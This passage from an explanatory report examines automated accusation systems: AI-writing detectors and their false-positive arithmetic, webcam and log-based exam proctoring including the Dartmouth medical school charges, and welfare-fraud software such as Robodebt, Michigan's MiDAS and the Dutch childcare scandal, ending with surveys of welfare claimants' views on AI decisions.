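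Vanderbilt's reasoning was sound for a 1% false-positive rate. At 0.03%, the highest rate plausible for Pangram 4.1 given Desai and colleagues' result, the same 75,000 papers would produce about 23 false flags. A university that decided in 2023 could reasonably reconsider, though it would have to test its chosen product on its own students' writing. The University of Kentucky cautions that accuracy shifts as AI models change, often within a semester.

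Detectors also have plenty of AI-generated text to find. Do cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates said they put such text directly into their assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. Teachers without software still form suspicions, as Yang's professor did, and they may be less accurate than the software. Pangram's own guidance reports 92% accuracy for people experienced in using AI for writing, and lower accuracy for linguists without that experience. If a university switches off its official detector, some teachers may also turn to free ones it hasn't vetted.

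Steptoe recommends keeping detectors as screening tools and treating any flag as a lead to follow up with the student. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then set the detector's threshold to stay under it. Both proposals are sensible, but detectors serve as screening tools only if someone follows up on the flags. At Australian Catholic University, staff cited high volumes of referrals and too few people to handle them.

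### Whether a better detector would remove the objection

The best detectors are already accurate enough on wholly AI-written essays that "these programs are unreliable" is a poor defence. By the base-rate arithmetic above, when one essay in ten is AI-written and the false positive rate is 0.01%, only about one flag in a thousand falls on an innocent person. The objection that detectors make mistakes is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023.

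The few innocent people still accused would be in a worse position, though. Gorichanaz calculated that even a false-positive rate of 0.02% would produce 80 false accusations a year at a university of 20,000 students who each submit 20 assignments. He added that a tool with a reputation for being infallible could leave them unable to defend themselves. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer describes a reader accusing him of using AI and citing Pangram, which had labelled part of an old post 100% AI-written with high confidence. DeBoer says that he wrote it himself and knew his word would not convince others. Nobody else can tell whether he is one of the rare errors, and the more accurate the detector is, the more reasonable it is to doubt his denial, even if it is true.

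A more accurate detector would still not give the accused a source to check. The newest chatbots go some way towards this by listing the features that led to their verdict, with quotations, and different models largely cite the same evidence. An accused writer could answer such a list point by point, which she cannot do with a percentage. When Desai and colleagues gave these chatbots one text at a time with a simple prompt, Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, wrongly flagged only one of the 9,687 human-written documents.

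But a quoted sentence is still evidence about style, and she cannot prove that a phrase was her own as conclusively as a matching source can prove that it wasn't. The reasons can also be bad. When Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, argued that a text must predate chatbots because of a date in it, its accuracy on AI-written texts built on human ideas fell from 80% to 35%. When the verdict was wrong, a fluent explanation made it look better supported than it was.

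People accept many instruments whose workings they can't inspect. They tolerate breathalysers, for example, partly because a driver can often have a second, different test. Newby's parents looked for something similar when they tried two more detectors. But detectors are poor checks on one another, because if one mistakes an honest essay for AI writing, the next may misclassify it for the same reason, and when they disagree, a student can pick the one that clears her. A better second test is a different kind of evidence, such as drafts, a version history, or a conversation in which the student explains her argument. That evidence is useful however good the detector is, because it can also show how a student used AI, which a score can't.

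This would burden students, who would have to keep records of their work in case somebody doubted them. Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students* reports a survey, commissioned by the student support company Studiosity, in which 52% of Australian students named being falsely accused of cheating among their top three fears about AI. A more accurate detector might reduce that fear if students believed it was accurate, but the faults that Marber found at Adelphi would remain even if Turnitin never made a mistake. Nor would a more accurate detector help an official who hears an appeal against his own decision to notice the rare case in which the detector was wrong.

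## Exam monitoring and the cheating charges at Dartmouth's medical school

Many universities moved their exams online during the pandemic and relied on software to watch the students, a practice known as remote proctoring. Students accused of cheating in an exam they took at home may have no evidence except their own account, whereas students accused of having a chatbot write an essay can sometimes show their drafts.

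### How a webcam produces a flag

Universities can monitor a remote exam in several ways, and often combine them. A lockdown browser stops the student from opening anything except the exam. A live proctor watches through the webcam. Cheaper systems record the session, use an algorithm to mark suspicious moments, and send the results to someone who is supposed to check them.

Respondus Monitor records students by webcam during exams. At least 1,500 American universities were using it when Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) studied its output in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*. The software flags a recording if the student's face disappears or a different person appears. It also flags a dropped internet connection or a low video frame rate, though neither is evidence of cheating. An algorithm turns the flags into a priority score of low, medium or high,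 and the instructor gets a report with the high scores at the top. Other products detect talking or track the student's eyes.

The companies stress that a person makes the final judgement about cheating. But Coghlan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* that if the algorithm is supposed to catch things an attentive person watching the same footage would miss, the person judging has to take those things on trust.

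In practice, schools reviewed only about 11% of the sessions flagged by software from ProctorU, a large proctoring company. In May 2021, ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling monitoring by AI alone, because schools were not reviewing the flags consistently, innocent students could be implicated, and instructors had too much extra work. The software could flag a student for rubbing her eyes or having a barking dog, and reviewing a one-hour exam taken by 150 students could take nine hours. ProctorU also sold human proctors, so it stood to gain from the announcement, though the 11% figure reflected poorly on its own customers. Higher Ed Dive reported that the software still flagged students after the change, with a trained proctor and one other person involved in the review.

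It is unclear what happened to the other 89% of flagged sessions. Instructors may have ignored them, in which case the software caught nobody and its false flags did little harm, or they may have penalised students without watching the video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks this second outcome was common and may have happened most of the time, but the 11% figure cannot show that.

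Yoder-Himes and colleagues found a similar gap in the records at the University of Louisville. Officially, instructors had never used the software as their main way of identifying cheating, and had cited it as supporting evidence in only three cases. But instructors said informally that they often relied on it and rarely reported those cases to the college. A student penalised in an unreported case would have no formal finding to appeal.

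### Whose faces the software flagged

The same researchers examined Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students in four large science courses in autumn 2020. They sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, using a photograph each student took at the start of the exam.

| Skin tone | Students | Average flags | Face detected | Exam time flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 78% of the exam | 7.6% |
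| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 87% | 3.3% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 92% | 1.6% |

Women with darker skin had the most flags on average. A few students with dozens of flags may have affected the averages, but the differences between the groups remained significant in rank-based tests, which extreme values distort much less. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) also found that proctoring software flagged some skin tones more readily.

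Yoder-Himes and colleagues then watched the recordings of the 298 students whose videos were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, and no sign that students with darker skin cheated more, though 12 cases are too few to compare groups reliably. The software had given eight of the 12 a low priority score. Across the whole sample, 18% of students had a medium or high score. If that share also held among the 298, about 54 of them had such a score, and only four of those (7%) showed possible cheating, compared with 4% of all 298. On that estimate, a medium or high score was weak evidence of cheating. The researchers could have missed cheating off camera, and they counted doubtful cases as honest.

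*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes a small controlled test by Bergmans and colleagues in which the software did even worse. Six of the 30 students cheated because they were told to. The software flagged none of them, and people who reviewed the recordings caught one.

A difference between groups doesn't establish what happened to any one student, as a Dutch case shows. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took exams under Proctorio, another proctoring program. According to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), she said that it logged her out several times and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face. Proctorio had not accused her of anything. She complained that it failed to recognise her because of her skin colour.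 The university denied this.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights first took her suspicion seriously in an interim ruling, because research had shown that facial recognition generally works less well on darker skin. Its final ruling, in October 2023, went against her on the software. Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the university had shown other causes for her login problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. But the institute found that the university had discriminated against her by leaving her complaint for seven months. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised to her but described the finding only as a lack of care in handling the complaint.

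### How Dartmouth turned web logs into charges

The Geisel School of Medicine at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire used a lockdown program called ExamSoft for remote exams and required students to keep a second device nearby as a backup. In January 2021, a faculty member reported possible cheating, and administrators began to suspect that students were using the backup device to open Canvas, the website where lecturers post course material.

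The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021) reports that the school's technology staff then searched the Canvas logs for 18 exams, covering more than 3,000 individual sittings, without the students' knowledge. They looked for activity on a course's home page during an exam, followed by activity on a study page related to the question. They found 38 possible cases of cheating.

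That is a small number for so many sittings, but a search this large can produce many false cases even at a low error rate. If an idle tablet produced the same pattern in 1% of sittings, the search would have found about 30 cases without any cheating.

A committee made up mostly of faculty dropped some of the 38 students because a professor had told students to use Canvas. In mid-March it accused the remaining 17 of cheating by email, based on flags a program had produced. Each student received a spreadsheet listing the exam, the question number, the times and the Canvas pages. It left out the wording of the question, the complete log, the time spent on each page, and whether Canvas had marked the activity as automatic.

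Students said they had less than 48 hours to respond, and some had two minutes to speak at an online hearing. Duane Compton, the school's dean, said the students had received all the data behind the charges.

### Why a student might admit to cheating she had not done

Sirey Zhang, a 22-year-old first-year student, was on spring break when he received an email accusing him of looking up material for one question in each of three exams. He said he had not cheated, but that the student affairs office suggested he would do better if he expressed remorse and pleaded guilty. He felt he had little choice, and agreed. The school suspended him, and he appealed.

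Natasha Singer, who reported the story for The New York Times, said in NHPR's *Amid Cheating Allegations, Many Dartmouth Medical Students Deny Charges* that six of the students she interviewed had received such advice. Compton denied that the office had advised students who said they were innocent to plead guilty. Both accounts could be partly true, since an official may think he is only explaining that remorse counts in a student's favour, while a frightened student hears an instruction to plead guilty.

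The committee dismissed seven of the 17 cases and punished the students in the other ten in April. It decided to expel three of them and gave the rest penalties that included suspension, failed courses and repeating a year, the last of which would cost nearly $70,000. According to school documents that The New York Times obtained, nine of the ten pleaded guilty, so at least two of the three students facing expulsion had pleaded guilty.

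It is unclear how many of the nine were innocent. The New York Times did not claim that nobody had cheated, and Singer told NHPR that she didn't know how many had pleaded guilty in the hope of a lighter penalty. But an innocent student could have had good reason to. Suppose she expects a penalty L if she pleads guilty and a heavier penalty H if she contests the charge and loses. If she thinks the chance of losing is q, pleading guilty looks better when

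L < q × H

If a student rates the harm of expulsion at 100 and of suspension at 60, and puts her chance of losing at 80%, her expected harm is 80 if she contests the charge and 60 if she pleads guilty.

A guilty student faces the same calculation, but an innocent student should have a lower q because a good hearing is more likely to clear her. With two days to prepare, an incomplete log and two minutes to speak, she may be hardly more likely to be cleared than someone who did cheat.

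This also determines how much a guilty plea proves. If 95% of guilty students and 90% of innocent ones would plead guilty under these conditions, a plea multiplies the odds that a student is guilty by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Yet when the school announced its decisions in April, a spokeswoman told Valley News (2021) that they included "multiple cases in which students admitted to the conduct in question". In an open letter, 166 students asked the school to disregard the confessions and give every accused student a full hearing.

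Psychologists who study police interrogation call an admission like the one Zhang described a compliant false confession, in which a person gives in to escape pressure or get a better deal but never believes the charge. In an internalised false confession, an innocent person comes to believe that she did it. An institution that records only the plea cannot tell either kind from a true confession.

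Pleading guilty may also have been a poor choice. If none of the seven students whose cases the committee dismissed had pleaded guilty, then seven of the eight students who contested the charge won. But the students with the best evidence were probably the most likely to contest it, so the nine who pleaded guilty might not have done as well.

### Why the charges collapsed

The students' main defence was that Canvas can create log entries when nobody is using it. Many students kept dozens of course pages open and rarely logged out. EFF (2021) examined logs from a student advocate and concluded that a phone or tablet could have requested the pages by itself. Some requests came in the same second that the student was entering something in the exam, and most of the pages had little to do with the questions. Canvas's documentation also warned against using these data alone to audit individual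 users or make other serious judgements about them. The New York Times reviewed the Canvas code and found that it sometimes generated activity without a user.

The school said that its analysis had excluded automatic activity and that a legal consulting firm had validated the analysis. But it had already cleared one student in an email saying that "automated Canvas processes" had probably created the data. Compton argued that the committee's dismissal of 28 of the 38 possible cases showed how careful it was, but the dismissals also suggest that the search pattern was a poor guide to who had cheated.

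None of this proves that all 17 students were honest. If, as EFF argued, the logs could not distinguish deliberate use from automatic requests, they could not clear the students either. Full logs might have made the distinction possible. The Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), a free-speech group that took up the students' case, argued in *Citing appalling due process failures at root of cheating scandal* that regular requests for irrelevant pages would suggest automatic activity, while a student who was cheating would have requested material matching each question.

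Students who could afford help did better. *Cheating investigation embroils Geisel in controversy*, a report in the college newspaper, *The Dartmouth*, describes one who escaped punishment after a cybersecurity expert showed that the logged activity was impossible. Several others whose cases the committee dismissed had brought in lawyers or technology experts. Some of those punished couldn't afford a lawyer, and others had trusted the school to reach a reasonable conclusion after it dropped the first few cases. "Other people didn't know to fight," one accused student said. Some students, then, didn't resist partly because they trusted the school, which is different from believing its charge.

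In June 2021, Compton dismissed all the remaining charges. He cited a further review and new information from Canvas's provider, but did not say what the information was. He had apologised to the students, and their records would stay clean. The decision came a month after The New York Times' first report and followed protests by students, faculty and alumni. It is hard to know whether he would have dropped the charges on the new information alone. FIRE's *Dartmouth drops cheating charges against med students, apologizes for flawed investigation* notes that the school had also promised to rebuild trust.

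A faculty and student committee surveyed students over two days in May. Nearly three-quarters of the 208 respondents distrusted the administration, and only 6% trusted the conduct committee to judge cases fairly. The school had 534 students, and the angriest may have been the most likely to respond. At most 17 of the respondents had faced charges, so most of the distrust came from students who had not been accused.

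### Proctoring since 2021, and whether people prefer a human

The Respondus study and the ProctorU figures describe software from 2020 and 2021, and companies may have since trained their systems on more varied faces. The University of British Columbia banned Proctorio in March 2021, with narrow exceptions, according to BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025). Dartmouth's medical school planned to hold its exams in person the following year. Meazure Learning's *What Human Proctors Offer That Software Can't*, which ProctorU's parent company updated in April 2026, still promotes human-led proctoring.

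Some other exams still combine AI flags with a human decision. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) describes proctors who weigh AI signals alongside their own observations before deciding whether to certify a score. The paper tests whether those decisions vary with the age, gender or nationality of the proctor or the test-taker.

Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Examiners*, found that test-takers had privacy concerns about remote proctoring but went along with it. When researchers repeated the survey four years later with 127 people, acceptance of every monitoring method had risen. They attributed this to the convenience of remote exams and to growing resignation about privacy, so the higher approval may partly reflect the kind of reluctant compliance seen at Dartmouth.

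No published experiment appears to have compared human and AI proctors on perceived fairness, anxiety or willingness to appeal. The closest surveys addressed other questions. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) surveyed 237 undergraduates to see whether worry about a false flag affected their exam performance. *Exploring the Impact* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2024) used 1,364 student surveys to examine whether proctoring made online courses seem more legitimate.

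Several Dartmouth students who had not been accused were so afraid of a similar search that they pressed the school for in-person exams with human proctors. Their request is only weak evidence that they would accept a human's accusation more readily, because in-person exams also avoid bedroom webcams and logs that could be misread. To test this, researchers could have honest students sit a mock exam and then send all of them the same notice of suspected cheating, naming a proctor as the source for some and software for others. They could offer a small penalty for admitting it and a larger one for contesting it and losing, then count how many innocent students confessed in each group.

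## Welfare fraud detection: Robodebt, Michigan and the views of claimants

The accused students at Dartmouth had little time to answer, but they knew they had been accused. Welfare agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan used software to accuse far more people, many of whom never saw the letter or didn't understand what it was for. When people didn't reply, the agencies treated their silence as proof that the accusation was true.

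### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office, often only as a total for the year. For years the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two sets of figures and flagged mismatches. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more exact figures.

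Robodebt is the popular name for the scheme that replaced most of this work from 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how it came about, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of its report. The scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and worked as follows:

1. Software compared the employer's total with what the recipient had declared.
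2. If they differed, the department wrote to the recipient and told her to go online and explain.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
4. If the average was more than she could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

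The third step can create a debt out of nothing. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, and that a recipient can earn A$100 before she loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A student works from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year. She earns A$1,600 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Then the job ends, and she claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been

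500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = A$150

The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$350 in each of 13 fortnights. It records a debt of A$4,550, and the penalty adds A$455, though she owes nothing. The debt would have been correct if she had earned A$800 every fortnight and hidden it. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay but not for those who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year. Austaxpolicy adds that it suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

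Officials had reason to doubt averaging before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services found in 2014 that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amount its staff calculated by hand. Some of these people did owe money, but more or less than averaging implied. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

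A welfare debt, like a shortfall on the Post Office's Horizon system, is a claim about money and does not necessarily imply wrongdoing, since an honest person can be overpaid by mistake. Adding a penalty turned the debt into a machine accusation, because the law allowed a penalty only if the recipient had failed to report a change in income. The commission found that nobody seemed to have considered whether there was evidence of such a failure. Ministers further blurred the difference between debt and fraud by discussing the scheme alongside a crackdown on welfare fraud, although the evidence before the commission showed very little such fraud.

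### Who had to prove what

Robodebt required recipients to show that they did not owe money for periods up to five years earlier. Previously, the department had to find out whether they owed anything. Its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. When recipients needed records from former employers, some employers had closed and others refused to help. Some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits.

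Many people never got as far as looking for payslips. The department wrote to the postal address or online account it had on file, though some recipients had left the benefits system years earlier. It left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to answer online. In the first pilots in 2015, which covered 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond. According to the commission's report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the same response rate in the full scheme would mean that 60% of the planned reviews ended in debts that were probably wrong.

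Cooperating could be just as costly. Some people logged on and confirmed their employer's name and the correct total for the year, as the letter had instructed. The department did not warn them that it would then average the total over the period the employer had given. The system treated their confirmation of this accurate income figure as agreement that they owed money. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

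The department blamed the recipients. According to a statement by the Labor MP Brian Mitchell in the Tasmanian Times, its secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told a Senate inquiry that the department had underestimated how many people "would not clarify, and would not engage". The pilots had already shown the department how many to expect, although the commission could not establish whether Campbell had seen the results.

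Staff who doubted the results could do little about them. A whistleblower reported that officers were not allowed to check the system's output against evidence that people had already supplied. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017, but the commission found that Campbell did not engage with what she wrote. The government has since accepted a recommendation to consult front-line staff about new programmes (Australian Government, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024).

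### Why so many people paid

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for holding the royal commission, estimates that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. So about 88% of those people had paid at least part of their illegitimate debt.

The 88% figure overstates acceptance, even in the narrow sense of complying. The department began deducting money from a recipient's current benefit if she had not agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days of the debt notice. It could also seize tax refunds and savings, and software issued most of the orders to do so, so some of the 381,000 paid without doing anything. Others paid under threat from debt collectors, who earned a share of what they recovered, or because they feared that the government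 would stop them from leaving the country, as the law allowed. The commission concluded that some people paid money they did not owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to prove that they did not owe it. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme.

Few people took their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions. The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) reports that 450 people brought a first appeal between July 2016 and March 2018, of whom 416 had received a decision.

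| Tribunal's decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left the debt unchanged | 265 | 64% |
| Changed the amount | 10 | 2% |
| Set the debt aside | 141 | 34% |

A Greens senator, Rachel Siewert, argued that the 34% cast doubt on the debts that nobody appealed. According to SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, the department replied that the debts set aside were less than 0.1% of the reviews that ended in a debt. If both figures cover the same period, there were more than 141,000 such reviews, and fewer than one in 300 led to an appeal.

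Siewert's inference was shaky because people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. The department's was much worse. It counted every debt that nobody had appealed as correct, although its debt notices did not explain the calculation, which made it hard for people to see why a debt might be wrong. By 2020 the government had accepted that it had to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, so the share of bad debts was hundreds of times higher than 0.1%. Some people with these debts had received too much benefit, but averaging could not show who they were or how much they owed.

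### How officials handled the rulings against them

The 141 successful appeals should have stopped the scheme. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. One of the department's lawyers concluded that the decision contained no legal error and gave no grounds for appeal.

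The department followed the instructions in that case and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do so quietly because first-level hearings were private, with only the applicant present, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains. The department did not tell other applicants or tribunal members about the rulings it had lost and chosen not to appeal. Some of the 265 people whose debts the tribunal left unchanged may have lost for that reason.

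In 2018 the Department of Social Services dropped an appeal that, as a government lawyer had noted, would have made the question of legality public. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case. They also tried to avoid a ruling in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato that June. But in September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told them that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government settled Amato's case in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income could not prove that anyone owed money, as Carney had concluded 32 months earlier.

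An accused person could therefore win their case without helping others who faced the same accusation. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court found that the government could have avoided the hardship by acting on the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could also have ended the scheme earlier. Officials misled him, and in April 2017 he reported that its rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited him as proof. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the government was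 preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It referred no one for prosecution because a criminal court could not have admitted key evidence, including the officials' own admissions.

People who trusted the Ombudsman's report in 2017 would have believed, reasonably but wrongly, that an independent body had checked the scheme. Bystanders often rely on such checks when deciding whether to trust a machine's accusation, but the checks are only as reliable as the information the accusing agency provides.

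The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, in addition to the refunds and cancelled debts. After the royal commission published evidence of what officials knew, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme also failed to save money. The government had expected to save A$4.77 billion, but the commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, not counting the 2025 settlement.

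### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that accused people of fraud outright. It compared claimants' records with data from employers and other sources. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could spread a person's pay evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, and so attribute income to weeks when the person had none.

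When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through her online account with the agency. One question was whether she had intentionally provided false information to get benefits. If she did not answer within ten days, the software recorded that she had committed fraud, and no employee needed to read the file. Many of those who did not answer had found work and stopped claiming, so they had no reason to look at the account.

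The agency then demanded the money back with interest, plus a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone accused of receiving US$1,000 too much would owe US$5,000 before interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the state could take the money from their wages or tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when their refund did not arrive.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% of them were wrong. This is not the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent claimants who were accused. In a second group of about 31,000 cases, in which an employee had played some part, about 44% of the findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the employees helped. But if employees had checked the software's work carefully, far fewer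 of the findings in the second group should have been wrong.

In 2015, people whose money the state had taken sued in a case that became *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. A lower court held that they had sued too late, because the deadline ran from the date of the agency's notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it ran instead from when the state seized their property, which mattered to people who had never seen a notice. In 2022 the same court decided by four votes to three that the claimants could seek damages for the violation of their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond before the state takes something from them. The state then agreed to pay US$20 million in a settlement that a judge approved in January 2024.

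### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, mostly during the 2010s. A risk-scoring model helped to choose which claims officials checked, and it raised the scores of claimants without Dutch nationality. If officials then found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution to the childcare costs, the authority could demand back the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Many parents could not find out which document was missing or what they had supposedly done. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Software played a smaller part than in Australia or Michigan, since officials and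 judges applied the rule that ruined people and the model only flagged claims for checking.

### When silence counts as an answer

In all three countries, missing evidence counted against the claimant. In Australia and Michigan the missing evidence was often a reply, and in the Netherlands it could be a document. People fail to provide these for many reasons besides guilt, such as a letter sent to an old address, an employer that has closed or a fear of official letters. Adelphi University had a similar default, under which a student remained responsible unless he contested the finding again.

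Treating silence as proof of debt makes a bad system look accurate. Suppose that software flags 1,000 people, of whom 200 owe money, and that everyone who replies gets the right result. If 60% of both groups do not reply, the agency raises 680 debts, 600 against people who did not reply and 80 against people who did, although only 200 people owe money. The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

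| What happens | Debts raised | False debts | Flags that end in a debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% do not reply, and silence counts as proof | 680 | 480 | 68% |
| 30% do not reply, and silence counts as proof | 440 | 240 | 44% |
| The agency investigates everyone who does not reply | 200 | 0 | 20% |

The first arrangement is the worst, but an agency that judges its software by the share of flags that end in a debt would rate it best. By that measure, a clearer letter with a phone number on it would make the software look less accurate. If only 1% of people with a false debt appealed, the agency in the first row would face about five appeals and could tell the public that hardly anybody objected.

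About 80% of the Robodebt letters from the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. In February 2017 the department improved its communication and added a manual step before averaging income. After that, only about 52% of the people who got a letter ended up with a debt. The department changed several things at once, so it isn't certain that the drop came from more people replying. But the original 20% was clearly too low an estimate of how many flagged people owed nothing.

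There is a reasonable argument for some kind of default, since people who had cheated would ignore a letter if nothing happened when they did. Civil courts give judgment against a defendant who never responds. Officials defended Robodebt in similar terms, calling averaging a last resort that they used only when someone had not provided better information. However, a court will usually want to know that the defendant received the claim. Robodebt's officials could also have asked the employer, as they had done before 2015, but the department had given up such steps to save money.

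The commission proposed letting people challenge a debt properly before it goes to collectors, and suspending recovery while a dispute continues, unless the law expressly provides otherwise. This would reduce the pressure to pay a debt before disputing it, but would help less with people who never open the letter.

### What claimants think of AI in welfare offices

Robodebt's designers did not consult welfare groups about how it might affect people. Surveying the public instead might have misled them, because people who have never claimed a benefit seem to misjudge what claimants want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied this in three surveys with 3,249 participants in total, reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*.

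The first survey had 987 participants, representative of the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. About 20% were receiving welfare. Participants imagined applying for a benefit that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide. An AI would be one to six weeks faster but would make 5% to 30% more false rejections. Participants rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as someone from the other group would, with welfare recipients answering as non-recipients and non-recipients as recipients.

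People who answered for themselves liked the AI more when it was faster and less when it made more mistakes. The researchers used these two effects to calculate that saving a week made up for about 2.4 percentage points more false rejections, or two to three more people wrongly turned away per 100 applicants.

The second survey asked about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. About half of its 1,462 participants were claimants. The public servant took four weeks to decide a claim. The AI was up to three weeks faster but made up to 20% more false rejections. To participants, each week saved made up for an increase of about 5 percentage points in false rejections.

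For each week saved, the British participants accepted about twice as many extra false rejections as the Americans, but a week was a quarter of the British wait and an eighth of the American one. In both countries, people accepted about 0.2 points more false rejections for each 1% cut in waiting time. The third survey, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, found about the same rate. The difference between the countries may therefore come from the surveys' design. People may also have judged each AI against the range of options in front of them, in which case a different range would have produced a different rate.

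These rates measure how much speed offsets error and do not show that people wanted the AI. In the British survey, when the AI was neither faster nor less accurate than a public servant, the average rating was 45.4, which slightly favoured the public servant. The wording is also a weakness, because respondents could take "10% more" false rejections to mean ten more people in every hundred, as the researchers do, or 11 mistakes where a public servant would make ten.

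Claimants favoured the AI less than non-claimants did, by an average of 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The gap is consistent but small compared with how much individual answers varied (about a fifth of a standard deviation), so many claimants liked the AI more than the typical non-claimant did. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's press release about the study, describes a "fundamental rejection" of AI by the people affected, which is stronger than these numbers justify.

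### Guessing what the other group wants

Participants who took the other group's side often got it wrong.

| Average difference, in points out of 100 | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' rating of the AI, compared with non-claimants' | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Non-claimants' guess about claimants, compared with claimants' real rating | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Claimants' guess about non-claimants, compared with non-claimants' real rating | −4.8 | −0.9 |

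In the US, non-claimants overestimated claimants' rating by about as much as the two groups' ratings differed. They seem to have assumed that claimants felt the way they did. British participants received £0.03 for each guess within five points of the other group's average, up to £0.60 in total, but non-claimants still failed to predict most of the gap between the groups. Their guesses were not detectably better if they knew a claimant, had claimed a different benefit in the past or expected to claim one soon.

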